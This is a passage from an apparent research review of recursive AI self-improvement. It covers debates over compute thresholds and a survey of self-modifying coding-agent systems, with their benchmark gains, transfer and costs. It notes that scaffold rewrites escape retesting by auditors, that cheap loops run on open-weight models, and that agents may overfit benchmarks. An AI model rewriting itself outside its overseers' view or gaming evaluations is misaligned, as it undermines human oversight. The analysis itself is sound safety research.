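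Several authors had already criticised the reliance on training compute for other reasons. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) used the term "Big Compute" for the approach of looking for danger in closed models on large, trackable clusters, and argued that small, open and augmented models were undermining it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major regulation, in force or in draft, assumed that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) added that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly come from its scaffold and the compute used to run it. A government could answer much of this criticism by regulating companies above a certain revenue instead of models above a certain size, but small groups would still be exempt.

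Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues draw the most explicit policy conclusion about self-improvement. They observe that the leading companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but mostly retest in response to training, for instance when a new training run finishes. If an agent rewrites its scaffold between tests, that change doesn't trigger a retest. They want auditors to track changes to the scaffold as well as to the weights. Frontier companies could adopt this fairly easily, but it would do little about someone who runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs, because that person has no auditor.

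Lowering the compute threshold enough to stop such people's harmful campaigns would also catch biomedical laboratories and call centres. Puri found that ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, filtering spam and transcribing customers' calls took more compute than the campaigns did.

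## Two other views: compute only delays the loop, or no loop runs away

danielms says that open-weight models are not the *immediate* problem, which leaves room for them to become one. Some writers expect that to happen. They think frontier-scale compute decides who reaches a dangerous loop first, and that everybody else arrives later. Others doubt that a loop can run away at any scale, in which case the argument about compute matters less than both sides suppose.

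### Compute as a head start

Scott Alexander comes close to the delay view when he counts on the leading companies' six-month lead to give people time to prepare.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published a grim forecast of AI development in 2025, thinks that people can slow the arrival of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group proposes slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, so that the world has time to get ready.

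How much time a frontier-only rule buys depends partly on how long small groups would need to catch up. Let *G* be the number of times more compute a dangerous loop needs than a group has, *r* the factor by which that requirement falls each year, and *s* the factor by which the group's own compute grows each year. The wait in years is then

*T* = log *G* / log(*r* × *s*)

Suppose a dangerous loop needed all the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, about 1,500 times what Harvard's cluster has, and that Harvard bought no more cards. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collect mostly run from threefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, Harvard would have to wait between 3.2 and 6.7 years to run the loop. But one of the studies they cite found that pretraining methods improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, against 2.5-fold at the frontier. At the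 small-scale rate, Harvard would wait 18 years.

The delay could even be permanent. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of efficiency and training compute. Once efficiency reaches 10, a group with 10 units of compute can improve only by adding hardware, while a company with 1,000 units keeps benefiting until efficiency reaches 1,000. The delay view therefore holds only if efficiency gains work on small machines as well as large ones.

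A rule that binds only the leading companies also can't delay the first dangerous loop for longer than independent outsiders need to catch up. If the rule holds the leaders back for ten years, but outsiders would have been three years behind them, it delays the loop by only three years. The delay would be longer if outsiders depend on the leaders' models and published methods, because slowing the leaders would also slow the outsiders. But the first outsider to get there would probably be a company just below the threshold, with far more compute than a university. A frontier-only rule is therefore unlikely to delay superintelligence until 2040 by itself. Governments would have to keep measuring the gap and extend the rule to smaller developers before the gap closed.

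### Naam's estimate of the feedback

The delay view assumes someone can eventually run a self-sustaining loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that today's loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

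Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship stayed constant, doubling the tokens would add about 7% more experiments. However, the number of experiments doesn't reflect any improvement in how well researchers choose them, and OpenAI may have lacked the chips to run more. Naam adds that the models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. He also cites Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to *maintaining* its pace, which suggests that some of AI's help offsets the growing difficulty of research.

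Naam's estimate refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own figures put the loop closer to the threshold. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort eventually yields about 1% more efficiency. That adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add at least another 1% to research effort, which gives their threshold of 15% per point. They estimate the actual figure at 9% per point by spreading the fourfold speed-up over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8.

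With the same threshold, a shortfall of five to ten times would mean each point adds only 1.5 to 3%. Over 16 points, that would have multiplied research productivity by 1.3 to 1.6. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, so Naam's figure is plausible, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, which the fourfold speed-up would clear but a twofold one would not. Among these estimates, the loop sustains itself only if the highest figures for algorithmic progress and for the speed-up are both right. That supports Naam's conclusion about the recent past. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because all these figures average over a period when the value of each point was probably rising, as Cunningham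 and colleagues point out.

### Lambert's three frictions

*Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. In it, Nathan Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, that each round must bring bigger gains than the last, and that the process must not lose efficiency. Lambert expects friction to break these conditions, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

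The first friction is that AI can automate only too narrow a range of research, mostly work that improves a single measure. Lambert recalls the excitement over AutoML, which tried to automate the search for model designs, and says it never changed researchers' jobs. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not enough to replace top researchers soon.

Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a task can be divided among *n* workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is

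1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

When *p* is 0.9, ten agents make the work 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and no number of agents makes it more than ten times faster. People also limit the speedup. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

Naam finds the same pattern in experiments with groups of agents. More agents solve many problems faster, but they help much less with harder problems, and the gains may stop altogether. A prominent apparent counterexample appears in Noah Smith's introduction to the essay, which says that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) treats mathematics as an exception because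 current methods work best on problems that people know how to state.

The remaining friction Lambert describes is competition for resources inside companies. Leaders decide which projects get chips, and they are unlikely to let AI models use billions of dollars of compute unsupervised. In the later essay, Lambert also doubts that companies preparing to sell shares can keep spending the same proportion of their growing compute on research.

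Of these frictions, narrow evaluators limit a hobbyist and a laboratory alike, but diminishing returns to extra agents limit the laboratory more, because in the example above ten agents already achieve more than half of the maximum speed-up. A hobbyist with a rented GPU has no research leadership to persuade, but has far fewer chips. If Lambert is right, runaway growth is less likely at every scale, and some of the largest companies' advantages matter less.

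### Other doubts, and the replies

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a more general philosophical objection, arguing that the idea of self-improving agents quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people rests on growth assumptions that lack sufficient support. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that a loop needs varied inputs and some outside signal, whereas agent swarms usually consist of copies of one model. It cites a study that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed.

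A new benchmark also suggests the loop is still weak. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, tested 13 frontier models on 45 tasks from AI research. They measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. But the best possible score can be unreachable. For example, no model can predict ordinary text with zero error, so a low percentage may still represent a useful improvement.

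Patel thinks AI research suits current models well. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test, whereas mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs. Patel also argues that much progress comes from combining existing ideas. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, dates from 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel grants that current models learn poorly, which makes them less productive. If Patel is right about research, compute may matter more, because many proofs take little compute to check, while a training method may need a large experiment.

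Recent progress also counts against part of Naam's case. Naam saw no sign of acceleration in September, but in November METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. This does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could cause a "growth spurt" that then fades, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred. Total compute falls by only about half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing.

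Progress could also fall between fading and exploding. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by a fixed date. If monthly rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, it would grow 1,024-fold in four months, compared with 16-fold under steady doubling, but it would still be finite. For growth to become infinite by some date, the time per round would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, which is hard if each round includes a training run. Naam could therefore be right that no explosion is coming, even if a company's loop keeps accelerating.

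AI could also be dangerous without an intelligence explosion. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should centre on one. In the introduction to Naam's September essay, Smith expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects with or without an explosion. A bounded loop could still take a model past a hazardous level of capability, and neither Naam's estimate nor Lambert's frictions rule that out.

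The sceptics' policy views also differ. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, sees concentrated power as the greatest risk and wants AI to spread widely. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that even if all research tasks were automated, people would still do the work between tasks and so stay in control. He considers closed-loop processes, in which people no longer do that work, a better target for regulators than compute thresholds. This approach could in principle cover small loops as well as large ones, although small ones would be much harder to detect.

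### Where the four views part

| View | Can a loop sustain itself? | Does it need frontier-scale compute? | Are frontier-only rules enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only frontier laboratories can run a dangerous loop | Yes, now or soon | Yes | Yes, at least for now |
| Cheap loops on open-weight models are enough | Perhaps, but a bounded loop can do harm anyway | No, once someone releases a capable model | No |
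| Compute only delays the loop | Yes, eventually | At first, then less each year | Only until others catch up |
| No loop runs away | Not on current evidence | It makes little difference to runaway growth | There is little runaway growth for them to prevent, and they miss small bounded loops |

The disagreements come down to these points of fact:

1. How much an agent gains by changing only its scaffold, and whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks. The case for cheap loops needs substantial gains, while Lambert's frictions predict that they soon level off.
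2. What such a loop costs, and so how many groups could run one.
3. Whether a small group can also improve an open-weight model's weights, and so get past the limit that a frozen model sets.
4. How capable the starting model must be. danielms thinks current open-weight models fall short.
5. What a loop needs besides compute to discover something useful, such as an evaluator that it can't cheat.
6. Whether more AI labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. If it can, the case for frontier-only rules loses its main support.
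7. How fast the compute requirement falls for groups with little hardware, which determines how long any delay lasts.
8. Which of these loops a frontier-only rule would actually cover.

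## What self-modifying agents gained and where they stopped

Since 2023, several research teams have measured how much an agent gains by rewriting its own scaffold, most of them building on an earlier team's system. They mostly use the same two coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, which an agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot has 225 programming exercises in six languages.

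### A program that improves programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is the simplest of these systems. Its core is an *improver*, a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for rewrites, and returns a better version. An improver is itself a program, so it can also rewrite itself, as long as there is some way to score improvers. STOP scores an improver by how good other programs are after the improver has worked on them:

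```
function meta_utility(improver):
    scores = []
    for (program, utility) in practice_tasks:
        new_program = improver(program, utility, model)
        scores.append(utility(new_program))
    return average(scores)

improver = seed_improver
repeat T times:
    improver = improver(improver, meta_utility, model)
```

In the last line, the improver rewrites itself. The model's weights stay the same throughout. *Dalek* (2026) briefly reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but not with weaker models. STOP carries only one improver forward, so it can't return to an earlier version that would have led to a better improver.

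### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing and kept an archive of every working agent so that new agents could branch from any of them.

Their starting agent was deliberately bare. It had a frozen model, a command line, and an editor that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round then went as follows:

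1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few children.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 SWE-bench tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks in the archive's top two, it attempts another 140, for 200 in total.
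5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent with score *α* (from 0 to 1) and *n* working children has a chance of selection proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to try the weaker but less explored agent.

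Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
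| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about recursion because it shows a version in which the agent writing the changes never improves. That version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the gain came from trial and error by an unimproved agent, and self-modification added the rest. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its ten-point advantage there is probably real.

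Without an archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad change made progress harder in every later round. The final SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that had scored below their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded those two.

### Choosing better parents

Maxime Robeyns and colleagues developed the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) at about the same time. It also has one agent that both solves coding problems and edits its own code, building on the best version so far. The "always modifies the best scorer" row above is for Zhang, Hu and colleagues' imitation of this approach.

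The designs of SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both assume that an agent that is good at fixing bugs will also have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this assumption by correlating the score each system used to choose parents with the best score among the chosen agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where 1 would be perfect prediction. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

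Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, instead scores an agent by dividing the total number of tasks that it and its descendants have passed by the total number they have attempted. The correlation rose to 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The SWE-bench figure is weighted toward agents with more test results, and without that weighting it falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's.

The team then gave all three systems the same starting agent and a budget of 800 task attempts. The starting agent solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. SICA raised that to 50.0%, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 53.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 56.7%. SICA's run broke down after 45% of its budget because its inputs had become too long for the model, so its result may be too low. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine.

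### Sharing what agents learn

Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Group-Evolving Agents* that a useful tool invented on one branch of the Darwin Gödel Machine never reaches the others. Their system picks two parents at a time and shows each the other's code changes, failed attempts and logs. Its best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools found during the search, compared with five for the best agent in their rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

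The main result, a rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, is hard to interpret. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 for the first 20 of 30 rounds and on the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last 10, so some of the gain came from a better model. The rerun switched models at the same point in its schedule, which makes the comparison between the two systems fairer, and reached 56.7%. But the two scores probably come from test sets of different sizes, because 56.7% is 34 tasks out of 60 and no whole number of tasks out of 60 gives 71.0%.

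The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but gives the agent better evidence when it edits itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its own attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch. The final Polyglot score was 93.2% with both kinds of comparison, 79.7% without comparisons across tasks, and 74.6% without comparisons across branches. The agents ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, so the experiment is more relevant to small groups than AIDE², which ran on closed models.

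A later system, Population-Centered Evolution, summarises how every agent so far has handled a task. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Group-Evolving Agents, using the same models and starting agent for both.

| System | Model attempting the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Comparison (SWE-bench, Polyglot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; o3-mini on Polyglot | 20.0 → 50.0% | 14.2 → 30.7% | No self-modification: 39.0%, 28.0% (50 tasks) |
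| SICA | GPT-5-mini; Qwen3-Coder-30B on Polyglot | 40.0 → 50.0% | 20.3 → 25.4% | Darwin: 53.3%, 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Same as SICA | 40.0 → 56.7% | 20.3 → 30.5% | Darwin: 53.3%, 27.1% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 → 71.0% | 38.2 → 88.3% | Darwin: 56.7%, 68.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3 → 78.3% | 50.8 → 93.2% | Huxley: 73.3%, 77.9% |
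| Population-Centered Evolution | DeepSeek-V4-Flash; V4.1-Flash on Polyglot | 52.0 → 72.1% | 65.1 → 96.7% | Group-Evolving: 68.9%, 90.8% |

The rows differ in their models, starting agents and sets of tasks, so they are not a ranking. The SICA figures come from a rerun by Wang, Piękos and colleagues.

### Most of the gain comes early

Yan and colleagues published the score of every agent in their runs, which shows where progress stopped. Each run produced two new agents per generation for ten generations. The starting agent solved 34 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks on average. In both runs of Population-Centered Evolution, one of the first two new agents solved 40 tasks, and the best of the 18 later agents solved 45. In one of these runs, an agent reached 45 in the third generation, and no later agent beat it.

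One run of Group-Evolving Agents was similar, scoring 41 in the first generation and reaching its best score of 43 in the ninth. The other started at 25, jumped to 39 in the fourth generation, and then gained only two more tasks. All four runs ended between 41 and 45.

On Polyglot, the team extended one run of each system to twenty generations. Population-Centered Evolution solved all 60 tasks in the third generation, so the benchmark could not measure any further progress. Group-Evolving Agents peaked at 55 tasks in the fourteenth generation.

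*CoEvoBench* (2026) finds the same pattern in a broader test of whether language models can keep improving agent systems. In most runs, the first new version achieved most of the total gain, and later rounds of feedback added much less. The paper concludes that models can improve a system once but have trouble using feedback from the improved system to improve it again.

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved for longer, perhaps because it started with a bare agent and a weaker model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run. Weng and colleagues report that their system improved fastest in the middle and late rounds, and suggest that it had collected enough useful ideas by then to combine them. But the switch to a stronger model also came late in the run, so this is poor evidence of acceleration.

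### What the agents changed

The Darwin Gödel Machine's most useful changes would be familiar to developers of coding agents. It learned to view part of a file and replace specific text instead of rewriting the whole file. It also learned to attempt a task several times, taking earlier attempts into account, and have a model pick the best answer.

Weng and colleagues list the score gain from each change in their best agent's history. The gains from seven changes add up to 60 points, more than the overall rise of 51, so the individual figures can't all be exact. Four of the changes account for 52 of the 60 points. The largest, which altered how the agent handles tests, added 22 points. Three rounds of work on the editing tools added only 8, so better editing tools were not always among the most important changes.

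One of the four, worth 10 points, is named "docutils_debug". Sphinx, a documentation generator, is built on the Docutils library, and Sphinx bugs make up half of the 50 tasks the team used to screen its agents. The name suggests that the agent was adapting to one project as well as becoming a better programmer.

### Compared with scaffolds that people built

A small group can download a decent scaffold without running a self-improvement loop. The argument about low-compute loops therefore depends on how much self-modification improves on the best scaffolds people have already written.

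Self-modifying agents have so far hardly outperformed human-built ones on SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched the best open-source agent with verified results but fell short of the best closed-source agents. Group-Evolving Agents scored 71.0%, compared with 71.8% for the human-built OpenHands, though OpenHands used a different model, GPT-5.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. They evolved an agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raising its score from 53.2% to 61.4%, and then tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a related set. On the 207 Lite tasks that aren't also in Verified, the evolved agent solved 40.1%, one task more than the 39.6% solved by SWE-agent, a leading human-built scaffold, with the same model. With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 47.8%, one task fewer than SWE-agent's best leaderboard entry, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet.

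Self-modifying agents did much better on Polyglot, where Group-Evolving Agents scored 88.3% and the human-built Aider, running on GPT-5, scored 52.0%. But Aider is a weak baseline, since Yan and colleagues' starting agent scored 65.1% before modifying itself, although it also used a different model from Aider's.

This weakens the case that low-compute loops add ability beyond what is already available, at least in programming, where thousands of people have worked on scaffolds. Self-modification may add more in fields where nobody has built a good scaffold yet. It also saves skilled labour, since these systems matched scaffolds that took expert teams many months to build.

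### Whether the gains carry over

The best scaffolds often help models that weren't used to develop them. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

Its Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 in each case. Most of that agent's changes may have made up for weaknesses that only o3-mini had.

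Later systems give stronger results. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot scaffold, without further changes, raised Qwen's score from 16.7% to 26.7% on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a multilingual benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold, evolved in the same way, slightly lowered the first score and barely changed the second. Yan and colleagues ran their evolved Polyglot agent on seven other models, where it scored an average of 25.7 percentage points higher than the starting agent.

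All of these tests involve programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried the Darwin Gödel Machine on two other problems, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The system's median score on both was zero, and it worked only after people rewrote the part that tells the agent what to improve.

### Luck, selection and extra attempts

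Scores on 60 tasks are noisy. Yan and colleagues tested their unmodified starting agent five times on one set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and it solved from 29 to 38 of them. The two-task gap between the Huxley and Darwin systems is much smaller than that nine-task spread.

Picking the highest scorer from many agents biases its score upward, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Yan and colleagues measured this bias by retesting their winners five times on the same tasks. The agent that had solved 45 tasks during the search averaged 42.2, and the winner from Group-Evolving Agents fell from 43 to 39.8. The starting agent had solved 34, so luck made up about a quarter of the first winner's apparent gain and about a third of the second's.

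The rest of the gain appears to be real. On 140 SWE-bench tasks not used in the search, the starting agent solved 50.0%, the Group-Evolving agent 70.0% and the Population-Centered agent 72.9%. Most of those tasks came from Django, a web framework that also supplied more than half of the tasks in the search. But on another 60 tasks from 12 different projects, the three agents solved 53.3%, 65.3% and 70.3%.

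Another possible source of bias in the Darwin Gödel Machine was that the model proposing improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed task, though the coding agent couldn't. The researchers read the resulting changes and found no sign of memorised answers. The changes also transferred to other models, which makes memorisation less likely to be the main explanation.

A more serious objection is that an evolved scaffold may score higher simply because it makes more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared five rounds of scaffold evolution with five independent attempts by the original agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. The original agent solved 68.2% of tasks in one attempt and 72.3% when it made five attempts and the model chose the best. The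 evolved scaffold solved 67.4%. When a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests, five ordinary attempts reached 82.0% and evolution 79.0%.

The comparison somewhat understates the benefit of evolving a scaffold, because a group can reuse a better scaffold on new tasks, whereas it would have to make repeated attempts again on each one. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues also found that their evolved scaffolds generalised poorly to new tasks. Their method differed from the Gödel machines, and they started from a more developed scaffold, which may have left fewer easy improvements to find.

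*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) proposes estimating how much of the gain comes from overfitting to the test tasks and how much from extra computation at test time, then treating the remainder as the most that could be general improvement. In many settings, overfitting and extra computation explain a large share of the gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts and choose among them, so some of its gain probably came from extra computation too.

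Evolution did clearly better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, adapting the scaffold to each game beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% for the same budget. The games give detailed feedback, and models start far from the maximum score. Self-modification might also help more on a hazardous task with those features than it does on bug-fixing.

### The limit that a fixed model sets

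The same scaffold performs very differently with different models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent solved 33.0% of tasks with o3-mini, 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a small group could gain about 10 points by switching to a newly released model, without running another round of the self-modification loop.

New tools can still extend what an agent does with a frozen model, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue, and Yan and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much room for improvement is left. In each run of Population-Centered Evolution on SWE-bench, the 20 evolved agents together solved 51 of the 60 tasks, while the best single agent solved 45. A scaffold that combined all their strengths might gain another six tasks, though some of those successes were probably luck. An untried tool might make it possible to solve some of the nine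 tasks that no agent solved, but the runs show no sign of open-ended improvement.

### Whether later rounds became more productive

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that agents can get better at improving agents. About 51% of the agents it produced could still edit code when improved agents wrote the changes, compared with 33% when the starting agent wrote every change. But the figure was also 33% in the version without an archive, even though its agents did modify themselves, so using the archive to select parent agents that could still edit code may matter as much as any gain in the agents' skill at making improvements.

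*Hyperagents* tests the question more directly by letting the agent rewrite the procedure that decides what to improve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote that procedure and the agent can't change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let agents evolve on the paper-review and robot problems, then froze each agent's improvement procedure and gave it 50 rounds to build a grader for Olympiad mathematics solutions. The original procedure made no progress in the median run, while the evolved ones produced graders with a median accuracy of 63%. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 62%.

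The evolved procedures had gained general aids, such as a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, so this is good evidence that an agent can become better at improving agents. But the size of the effect is misleading. The original grader scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and fixing that was part of what the evolved procedures did.

The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the improvement procedure keep changing, agents with the earlier experience reached 64% and agents without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience sped up progress at first but did not clearly raise the final score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

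The other experiments don't show later rounds becoming more productive either. The ignition test by Srikanth and colleagues was inconclusive. In Yan and colleagues' two SWE-bench runs of Population-Centered Evolution, the average number of tasks a new agent solved rose from 39.3 in the first five generations to 42.0 in the last five in one run, and from 39.5 to 39.9 in the other. If later rounds had become more productive, these averages should have pulled further and further ahead of the starting agent's 34, but most of the increase had come by the second generation.

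## What the published experiments cost

Most of the money spent on a scaffold loop goes to whoever runs the model. The most expensive run with a published estimate is the Darwin Gödel Machine's on SWE-bench, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues say took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Weng and colleagues estimate that Group-Evolving Agents cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

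Some later runs cost less than $10. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines on an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for about $45 and $30 respectively. Their own system, ELITE, cost about $8. In each round, it writes seven separate changes to the same agent, reads the resulting programs, and builds one new agent from the compatible parts. It checks only that the candidates run and still have working tools, without testing them on benchmark tasks. Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, also used no task tests. Their agents learn from records of their earlier attempts to edit themselves, and the cheaper of the two searches cost $4.03.

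Two other runs had different kinds of expense. In *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, the coding-agent company Cline describes letting an agent improve its scaffold around Kimi K3. In *Evolving Ensemble of Agents*, Yu and Yang (2026) had agents redesign part of a small neural network while also revising their own instructions. Each of their tests required training the network, so the run needed graphics cards as well as a language model.

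| Run | Models | Time | Cost | Computing used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 weeks | $22,000 | 80 new agents | SWE-bench Verified, 20.0 → 50.0% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | $13,000 | 60 new agents | SWE-bench Verified, 20.0 → 71.0% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Same | Not given | $1,500 | 40 new agents | Polyglot, 38.2 → 88.3% |
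| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini | Not given | Not given | 517 CPU-hours | SWE-bench Verified, 40.0 → 56.7% |
| Cline's scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 17 hours | $680 | 1 billion tokens | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 69 → 79 of 89 tasks |
| Darwin rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 hours | $45 | 2.9 billion tokens | SWE-bench Pro, 60.0 → 86.7% |
| Huxley rerun | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16 hours | $30 | 2.1 billion tokens | SWE-bench Pro, 60.0 → 88.3% |
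| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 hours | $8 | 80 million tokens | SWE-bench Pro, 60.0 → 85.6% |
| SelfSearch | DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash | Not given | $4 | Two lines of ten agents | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 65.2 → 73.0% |
| Evolving Ensemble of Agents | GPT 5.4 | 10–15 hours | Not given | 20–30 GPU-hours (A40 cards) | A network that handles more examples than it trained on |

The results are not comparable across rows because the starting agents and tasks differ, although the three DeepSeek runs on SWE-bench Pro used the same 60 tasks.

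Processor time is a poor guide to the cost of running the model. Wang, Piękos and colleagues report that the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours for 800 task attempts, while the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. But the processors spend much of that time waiting for a model that runs elsewhere, and the Huxley system saves time partly by starting new work before other attempts finish. In the DeepSeek reruns, it was 2.8 times as fast as the Darwin system but used only 28% fewer tokens.

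### What Cline's $680 bought

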